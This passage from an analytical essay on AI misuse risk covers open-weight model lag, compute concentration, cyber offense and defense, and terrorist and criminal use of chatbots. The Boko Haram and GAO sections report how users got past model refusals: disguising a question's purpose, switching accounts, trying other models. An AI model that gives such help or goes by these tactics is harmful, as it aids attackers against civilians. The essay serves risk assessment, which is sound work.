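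The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that all models shouldn't be measured with the same set. Old benchmarks can make the gap look small because every recent model does well on them. General scores can also hide weaknesses in a single field. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Epoch AI's October estimate for cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 had 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

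The 8-to-10-month lag was measured on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are not supposed to see in advance. The analysis divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart, and timed how long open-weight models took to reach each level after a closed model had. The lag on the nine public benchmarks was four to six months. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for well-known public tests, so public scores overstate how well their models do on unfamiliar problems.

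Private tests are biased too, and make the gap between open-weight and closed models look larger than it is. Researchers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and some hosts run them badly. A few closed developers have also had access to tests that were supposed to be private. For someone who wants to do practical work with a model, the true gap is probably between the general index's four months and the ten months at the top of the private tests' range.

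### Unreleased models and restricted release

All these estimates leave out models that developers have kept entirely private. Researchers outside the companies can't test them, and Epoch AI includes only models with enough public results. Epoch acknowledges that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap between open-weight models and the best models in existence is therefore larger than the published lag.

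Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July. Measured from release, the lag is three months, though the capability has existed for six. If the developer had waited until July to release the model, the measured lag would have been zero, but outsiders would not have had the capability any sooner. A shorter measured lag can therefore mean that open-weight developers are getting faster or that closed developers are waiting longer to release their models.

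Some developers deliberately delay wider release. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and that the project aimed to give them a head start before attackers had similar models. By September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, so the head start lasted about five months at most, which was useful but not long enough to repair everything.

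In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this as a way to let safety measures keep up with development. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Other developers wait for shorter periods. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart.

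Holding a model back prevents customers from buying access to it, including those who would misuse or distil it. But a company can delay only its own model, and others can still sell comparable models or publish the weights. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 in April, the same month Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and the two are only three points apart on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Judging by Raschka's figures, open-weight models would lag roughly twice as far behind the closed frontier if Chinese companies alone stopped publishing weights. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, compared with 93 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

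### How far premise 2 holds

Premise 2, that non-state actors can get access to frontier AI, is true if access means being able to use a model after a delay. They can immediately rent the best models on general sale, but on the developer's terms. Within about four to ten months, they can usually run a model of similar ability free of those terms, but by then it is no longer at the frontier. They still need hardware or a host, but many criminal gangs could afford the prices AISI reports.

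Kreps's claim that AI needs neither heavy capital nor specialised science applies only to using frontier models, because only a few AI developers can build them. What an outside actor can do with a model several months old depends partly on how much its opponents' models have improved in the meantime.

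## Does having a capable model put a small actor level with the leaders?

Premise 3 is that access to frontier AI makes an actor about as capable as the leading states and companies. This is true by definition for the few leading AI developers, but mostly false for outside actors. Someone who downloads a model usually gets it months after the leaders had something as good, and has far fewer computers to run it on. But a lot of harm takes a certain level of skill rather than parity with the leaders, and AI at any given level gets cheaper every year.

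### Cheaper training helps large and small developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could correctly label 93 per cent of the pictures in a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. Chips had become cheaper for the computing power they offered, and researchers had found training methods that needed less of it. One formula combines the two:

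p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here, i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts money into computing operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Both functions improve over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the number needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of training a model to a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 each year (1.41 × 2.52).

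Rising efficiency lowers the price of any fixed level of performance, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Greater efficiency also lets a fixed budget buy better performance, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit too, so they usually reach new capabilities first and are well beyond them by the time others get there.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A leader spends $270 million a year on training and a small developer spends $10 million. Training efficiency triples every year. A dangerous capability, X, needs training that would cost $810 million at year-0 prices and with year-0 methods. The table shows how much training each budget buys, in millions of dollars at year-0 efficiency.

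| Year | Leader | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 10 |
| 1 | 810 (reaches X) | 30 |
| 2 | 2,430 | 90 |
| 3 | 7,290 | 270 |
| 4 | 21,870 | 810 (reaches X) |

The small developer reaches X three years after the leader. By then, the leader can afford 27 times as much training as X requires. The delay depends only on the ratio of the budgets and the growth rate: ln(270/10) ÷ ln 3 = 3 years.

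Suppose the leader also doubles its budget every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report that large developers have done. In year 4 it can afford 108 times what X requires. The small developer still reaches X in year 4, because the leader's extra spending widens the gap but doesn't stop others from reaching X.

A sudden improvement in training methods would let the small developer reach X sooner. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was such an improvement because it let chips process all the words of a training text at once instead of one by one. Suppose someone publishes a method in year 2 that needs only a tenth of the computing power. The small developer's budget then buys the equivalent of $900 million of training instead of $90 million, so it reaches X two years early. The leader gains by the same factor, so it is still 27 times ahead. But governments have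 only one year, instead of three, to prepare for X to spread after the leader reaches it.

If the leader found the better method and kept it secret, the small developer would gain nothing at first. Secrecy has become more common. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023.

All of this assumes each developer uses only models it has trained. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can have X without paying for training. The three years in the example then shrink to the few months that researchers measure for open-weight models.

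### A constant ratio and a rising level

A follower can stay equally far behind the leader and still become much more dangerous. Suppose capability, in some arbitrary unit, doubles every six months and the follower is six months behind. The follower will always have half the leader's capability, but after a year it will have four times the capability it started with.

| Months from start | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
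|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| 36 | 128 | 64 | 2 |

The leader is always twice as capable as the follower, but the follower's ability still grows 64-fold in three years. If an attack requires 50 units of capability, the follower can carry it out after about 34 months, six months later than the leader could.

Hacking has followed almost exactly this pattern. The research firm Lyptus measures an AI model's hacking skill by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models are 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they can complete tasks about half as long. The best models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, could complete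 tasks that take an expert about three hours, and developers have since released stronger models.

The constant ratio matters most when two sides compete directly. Pilz and colleagues cite automated share trading, where a program slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. Similarly, an armed group whose planning software improves 64-fold does not catch up with an army that has the same improvement and uses its software equally well.

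Some targets, such as the human immune system or the control system of an old chemical plant, change little from year to year. Whether an attacker can harm them depends only on the attacker's own ability, even if someone else has a better model. Most targets fall somewhere between fixed and constantly improving. A large bank updates its defences all the time, while a small water company may run the same equipment for twenty years.

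Followers also catch up fully on tasks where performance has a limit. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the richest laboratory now has no useful advantage in reading them. Models are probably close to the limit in writing believable scam messages in a foreign language too.

### One copy or a million

What an actor can do with a model depends on the model's quality, how many copies the actor can run, and how long each copy can work on a problem. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when Lyptus let it use ten million tokens per task instead of two million. At one doubling of task length every 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress.

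Using extra tokens helps a small actor with a small number of tasks. At the prices AISI reported, ten million tokens cost less than $10. If an older model gains as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did, a criminal could make up for a lag of several months by spending a few dollars more on each attempt. But the leaders can do the same for millions of tasks at once.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform the same number of operations per second. The table compares its median estimates for December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with a rough figure for a single rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips.

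| User | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| One rack | about 180 | |

A rack like this costs several million dollars, which a rich criminal gang could afford. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that the roughly 48,000 racks sold by the end of 2025 could together produce about 500 million tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. This figure assumes the long inputs typical of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). It works out to about 10,000 tokens a second per rack, enough to run about 300 agents if each needs 35 tokens a second.

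Three hundred AI agents hacking around the clock would be a formidable group. But OpenAI used almost 10,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025, enough to run nearly three million such agents by the same rough estimate. Three hundred agents may be more than anyone needs to plan one attack, but they are far too few to search all the world's important software for flaws or to do research faster than a leading laboratory.

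The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The capacity to run agents grew faster, increasing 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. The same memory could run billions of agents based on efficient open models.

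Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The largest sites are far too big for a private group to build or hide. In November 2026 the biggest was an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, used by Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Even large companies can fall behind at this pace. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee.

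A group can rent AI hardware instead of owning it. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Josh You, 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. The five developers in the table had used about 6 million at the end of 2025, so most of the world's AI hardware was being used for something else, and cloud companies rent out a good part of it. A group that rents is limited by money and by the risk that the cloud company notices what the group is doing. Renting may also get more expensive. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply them about 3.4-fold. It expected a shortage to raise the price of frontier models and push ordinary users towards smaller, cheaper ones.

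### When a weaker model is enough

Better models and greater numbers do not guarantee the leaders an advantage. Lohn points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that a better model brings no benefit if the task is simple enough for a worse one. A cheap model may even do better if the outcome depends on the number of attempts. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. If that continued, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years.

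Some dangerous models may never need much computing power. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes and took about a thousandth as much computing power to train as GPT-3. Specialised tools like this could help someone design a biological weapon, so in biology the biggest spenders will not always be the first to find a dangerous capability.

Another common argument is that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to stop every attempt. Lohn collected nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and this one has an exact counterpart on the other side: an attacker has to get through every layer of defence. Both can be true. Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

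1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a target has three independent layers of defence and each stops 90 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 10 per cent. AI lets attackers make more attempts with the same resources, which helps them most when a failed attempt has no consequences for them and defenders learn nothing from it.

How much one success helps also depends on the attacker's goal. A ransomware gang can try thousands of companies and be satisfied with any that pays. A group that wants to paralyse a government has to disable several particular systems at about the same time. If it needs ten of them and has a 63 per cent chance with each, it will get all ten about once in 100 tries, assuming the outcomes are independent. They may not be, because ten agencies that use the same faulty software could all fail together,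 and Lohn lists such shared weaknesses among the attackers' advantages. Still, the argument that one success is enough supports fears of crime and sabotage much better than fears that a small group could overpower a state.

Small groups may also adopt new tools faster. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open weights, as saying that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A gang can therefore benefit from a model before a hospital does, even if the gang gets access later. Suppose a gang gets a model six months after its first release and needs one month to put it to use. It would be using the model after seven months. A hospital that could have bought an equally good model on the first day, but needs a year to approve, test and install it, would start using it after twelve.

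But most of the hospital's software comes from companies that can find and repair flaws for all their customers at once. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, similarly says in the same article that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Faster adoption therefore helps attackers mainly against organisations that run old equipment and have nobody to update it for them.

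### Can early access for defenders make up for this?

Leaders who reach a dangerous capability first can use it for defence before anyone else has it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that advanced models could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They add that when models stop getting much better at a task, large companies could still defend effectively by running more copies. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main test of early defensive use so far, and its head start lasted about five months at most.

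A head start is long enough only if defenders can find a flaw, repair it and get the repair onto users' machines before attackers have a similar model. Suppose the head start is five months, finding a flaw takes one month and repairing it takes two. A cloud service can install the repair on its own computers within a day, so it finishes almost two months early. A factory that takes another six months to install it finishes four months late. The factory may be worse off than if nobody had published a repair, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. The WannaCry worm spread widely even though Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier.

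Early access also helps defenders only with the flaws their model finds. A weaker model will often find the same flaws, but different models search differently, so an attacker may find one that the defenders missed. The time defenders have is also shrinking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that open models leave defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

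Computer security may improve in the long run. Lohn expects that expert-level AI could give small organisations skilled defenders that only large ones can afford now, although it would also give more attackers expert skills. Some defences hold however clever the attacker is. Nobody can guess a long random password faster than their computers can try the possibilities. Engineers can also prove mathematically that certain programs are secure, as long as the hardware behaves as they assume, and AI could make such proofs practical for ordinary software. Lohn concludes that hacking is too varied for a single answer about whom AI will favour. This seems right, since the answer may be opposite for a cloud company and a factory.

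Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June 2026, around the launch of Claude Fable 5, and again in September, and found no detectable increase. This is only weak evidence that defences were keeping up, because the polls covered individuals, while gangs often prefer to attack companies and public bodies. The second poll also came before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

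Early access helps defenders least against biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-predicting model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Even if AI designed a vaccine on the first day, companies would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people, and a few months' lead in AI wouldn't make any of those steps fast enough. Defenders would also need to know which disease to prepare for. Protections such as good masks and clean indoor air avoid this problem for many airborne diseases, but governments have to pay for them before an attack.

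## How much has AI helped armed groups, criminals and novices so far?

The most detailed evidence about an armed group's use of frontier AI comes from north-eastern Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge held 57 interviews there with 27 former members of Boko Haram in summer 2025 and early 2026, and published her findings in July 2026. The interviewees came from the two main rival factions, one of which, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to Islamic State's international network. According to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and driven about 3.1 million from their homes.

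### Boko Haram's AI units

Both factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people behind the front line. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* explains that the teams questioned AI models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the models and had to pass their questions up. The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, so the group seems to have relied on ordinary chat services rather than models running on its own computers.

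Islamic State taught ISWAP how to use these services. Its operatives supplied encrypted laptops and held training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one of them for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other branches of Islamic State. ISWAP's rival faction learned from other jihadist contacts. It is striking that a group wanted teachers even for a tool as simple as a chatbot. Al-Qaeda learned suicide bombing from Hezbollah in a similar way.

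The units used AI to identify captured military equipment, keep stolen weapons working, and plan and review attacks. One former member said it had helped make the group's bombs more powerful. Another recalled a battle in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. ISWAP used AI to work out how motorcycles could jump the trenches around fortified army bases. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died practising the jump and eight managed it.

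The models refused some requests, but former commanders described the refusals as manageable. Trained users disguised the purpose of a question, switched accounts or tried another company's model. Tests by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use the internet, suggest why this worked. Models refused only 57 per cent of prompts taken from real terrorism cases, according to ASIS, and about 80 per cent of those about explosives, according to DW. Suppose someone puts a question about explosives to six models, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one answers is

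1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

The true figure is probably lower, because the most dangerous questions are likely to fail everywhere. Still, if a safeguard stops four requests in five, far more than one persistent user in five will get through. Most of the use in Juelich's study took place in 2024. The AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then, and she did not test whether the same tricks still work.

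### How much difference did it make?

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's fighting and, according to HSToday, does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS quotes a passage from her study about coordinated drone attacks on several sites that would be "impossible with any single enhancement alone". This passage refers to several improvements working together, and the group might have got some or all of them without AI.

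ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last active in 2024. They were well placed to know what the AI units did. However, they were recalling events at least a year old, and former members of an armed group may exaggerate its abilities or tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear. Nobody compared units that had AI with similar units without it. Islamic State had also long passed on weapons skills and drone knowledge through the same contacts, so even a clear improvement after 2023 would be hard to attribute to chatbots alone.

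Two think-tank papers argue that AI is likely to change terrorism gradually. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes the likely result as "cumulative rather than revolutionary", as extremists use AI features in everyday software. Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, call AI a "novel yet dangerous tool" but also doubt the most alarming forecasts. Juelich, however, argues that analysts have seriously underestimated how far terrorist groups have adopted AI. Most public evidence comes from what groups post online, which is largely propaganda, so it would not reveal a team advising commanders in a camp.

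These views conflict less than they seem to, because Juelich's strongest evidence is about adoption and the think tanks' forecasts are about effects. ISWAP began training its leaders to use AI within about a year of ChatGPT's release, which is fast for an insurgent group in a poor rural area. But nearly everything the former members described improved something the group already did. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* also interprets the study this way, calling AI a "force multiplier".

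Older technologies also helped terrorists in this limited way. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* describes how the Provisional IRA began using a Swiss timer, made to remind motorists about parking meters, in its bombs in the 1970s. The timer was cheap and reliable but helped with only one part of the group's work. A group can ask a chatbot about almost every part, from repairing a truck to reviewing a failed raid, and these small gains could add up to more than the timer provided.

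On the present evidence, Boko Haram has gained a local advantage from AI. It held its largest territory in early 2015, years before it had any AI, and lost most of it within months to the armies of Nigeria and its neighbours. Some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, but the group has so far used AI only with conventional weapons.

### Criminal hacking

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers used programs that let an AI model operate hacking tools by itself. Security testers originally used such programs to look for weaknesses in networks they had permission to attack. Criminals have combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold closed ones. The most prominent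 of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed hackers use it.

The NCSC had not seen any new kind of attack. It wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that basic security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Compared with human attackers, the AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from their mistakes and cost little to run in large numbers. They also left many signs that a defender could notice, though the NCSC warned that later agents may be stealthier.

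The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise without any rise in the total number of attacks, for example if a gang that used to break into companies by hand now uses an agent. Noisy attacks are also easier to recognise, so the NCSC may be catching a larger share of them. At the start of November its head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. AI was already helping software companies find far more flaws than before, but *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate. The increase that the NCSC described three weeks later could be the beginning of such a rise, or it could mostly reflect attackers switching to AI tools.

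Organisations with poor security are worse off in either case. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but that an attacker can now find in minutes. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. Most criminals want money, and they can get it by exploiting old weaknesses as long as enough companies leave them unfixed.

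### What the models can do in tests

In recent tests, AI has gone well beyond anything the NCSC saw criminals do with it. The table shows results from AISI and Epoch AI. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network AISI has built.

| Model | Can anyone download it? | Test | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Zero Energy | No successful runs | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | Zero Energy | Succeeded in every completed run | Not reported |
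| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Zero Energy | Succeeded in all 12 runs | $168 for the median run, about $50 for the fastest |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Three other protected networks | About as good as Claude Mythos 5 | About $42 per success |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | Recent Firefox security fixes | Working attacks for six releases | About $1,000 per release |

AISI built the test network Zero Energy in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security than AISI's earlier test network, The Last Ones, and that AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. The two Astra models found their own routes without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

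Twelve successes in 12 runs are unlikely to be luck. A model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent on this network would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the test covered only one network, and the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

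The test also had no security team trying to stop the attack. That may be the most important difference from a real company, because the agents the NCSC has seen tend to set off alarms, and an agent that does so can still get a perfect score if nobody is monitoring them. The NCSC still took the result seriously, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) the same day. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

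Criminals can't download either Astra model. AISI tested the best model they can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its new networks and didn't have to get around any refusals. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful attack. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete AISI's hardest network. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, as AISI estimated in July, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, between March and June 2027. An open-weight model could solve the hardest network sooner, since the older GPT-6 Astra also solved it.

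Epoch AI's test is closer to what a criminal could do today, because GLM-5.3 was already available to anyone. Repairs to the Firefox browser can appear in its public code before users receive the update. Attackers can use that time to work back from the repair to the flaw, so even people who install every update immediately are exposed for a while. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim would only have to click once.

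A thousand dollars is very little for a ransomware gang. If a new release came out every four weeks, developing an attack for each would cost about $13,000 a year. But each attack stops working on a computer once the user installs the update, and the gang still has to lure people into clicking, get past any other defences and turn the access into money. A gang that can already get into companies through stolen passwords and old software may not think this worth the trouble.

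The incidents so far show a local advantage for criminals. The tests make it more plausible that hackers using AI could cause mass harm, but paralysing a country would still take many successful break-ins. Nothing in the NCSC's account did nearly as much damage as the NotPetya attack in 2017, years before any of these models existed. The gap between test results and real incidents could narrow quickly, though. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

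### Getting a plan and carrying it out

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested whether chatbots would help plan terrorist attacks. In April 2026 its staff randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. Each chatbot produced a plan with specific targets and timing in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, says that every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but that investigators got past them with common techniques.

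The information was not new, but the GAO is concerned that the chatbots assembled it within hours, when the same work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. The longer time is an estimate, since the agency didn't have a second team try to produce the same plans with a search engine. It also ran the test only once on each platform, so we can't tell from the results how often an attempt would succeed. The companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

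The GAO checked the plans using research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one expert was the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Expert approval makes a plan credible, but a real attacker would also have to buy the materials without arousing suspicion, build a working device and keep the plot secret.

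ABC News reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of one of its models. Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, which they then carried out. But people have committed mass shootings without AI for decades, and it is hard to know whether AI changed what these attackers did.

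Boko Haram can make much better use of a plan than a lone beginner can. It has weapons, explosives and experienced fighters, and it can try out an idea, see what goes wrong and ask the AI again. The 18 deaths in motorcycle training show that a group may be willing to accept many deaths in such a trial. If AI mainly supplies planning and advice, it should most help attackers who already have everything else. This fits the local gains that the former members described.

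### A laboratory trial with novices

Planning is also much easier than execution in biology, where a successful attack could kill far more people than a bombing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

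The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The experiment used a harmless virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

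The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI were therefore 0.79 times as likely to finish, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

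The trial was inconclusive because the work proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, while specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Its result therefore doesn't prove that AI is no help to novices.

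The study found signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. If AI helped at every step, the gains should multiply over a long project, as in the example based on Aum Shinrikyo. Here, no more people finished the whole project with AI than without it, but the numbers are too small to rule out such an effect.

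The participants' experience suggests that tacit knowledge was part of the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. The people who used AI most did no better at cell culture than those who used it least. The AI group's belief that the models were helping declined between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. The models also made mistakes that a beginner might not notice, especially in a task that involved assembling DNA.

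In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Aum had to equip its own laboratories and find its own bacteria. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help and practise getting better answers from a model. Trained scientists may also gain more from AI than these novices did, since they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a group that includes a few biologists.

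Its results are also weak evidence about today's models. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Anthropic's judgements have become more cautious since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which covers help with existing weapons. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

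Anthropic is judging its own products, and its decisions are about precautions, so they don't show that anyone has made a weapon with Claude's help. But they do give a reason not to rely on a trial from the summer of 2025, which found no clear sign that AI gave novices the ability to cause mass harm. Nobody has published a trial of similar size with the models of late 2026, so we can't yet say whether that finding still holds.

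### The first major attack

In the Belfer Center paper of October 2026, Stephen Casper, Juelich and others conduct a pre-mortem on terrorism. They imagine that a first major attack with AI's help, whether cyber, biological or chemical, has already happened, and examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. They think such an attack would depend partly on how capable the model is and partly on choices made throughout its life.

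The paper ends with two imagined scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Casper and colleagues made the predictions in a form that events could prove wrong. This is unusual in a debate where many people say only that AI "could" help terrorists, a claim that no number of years without an attack would disprove.

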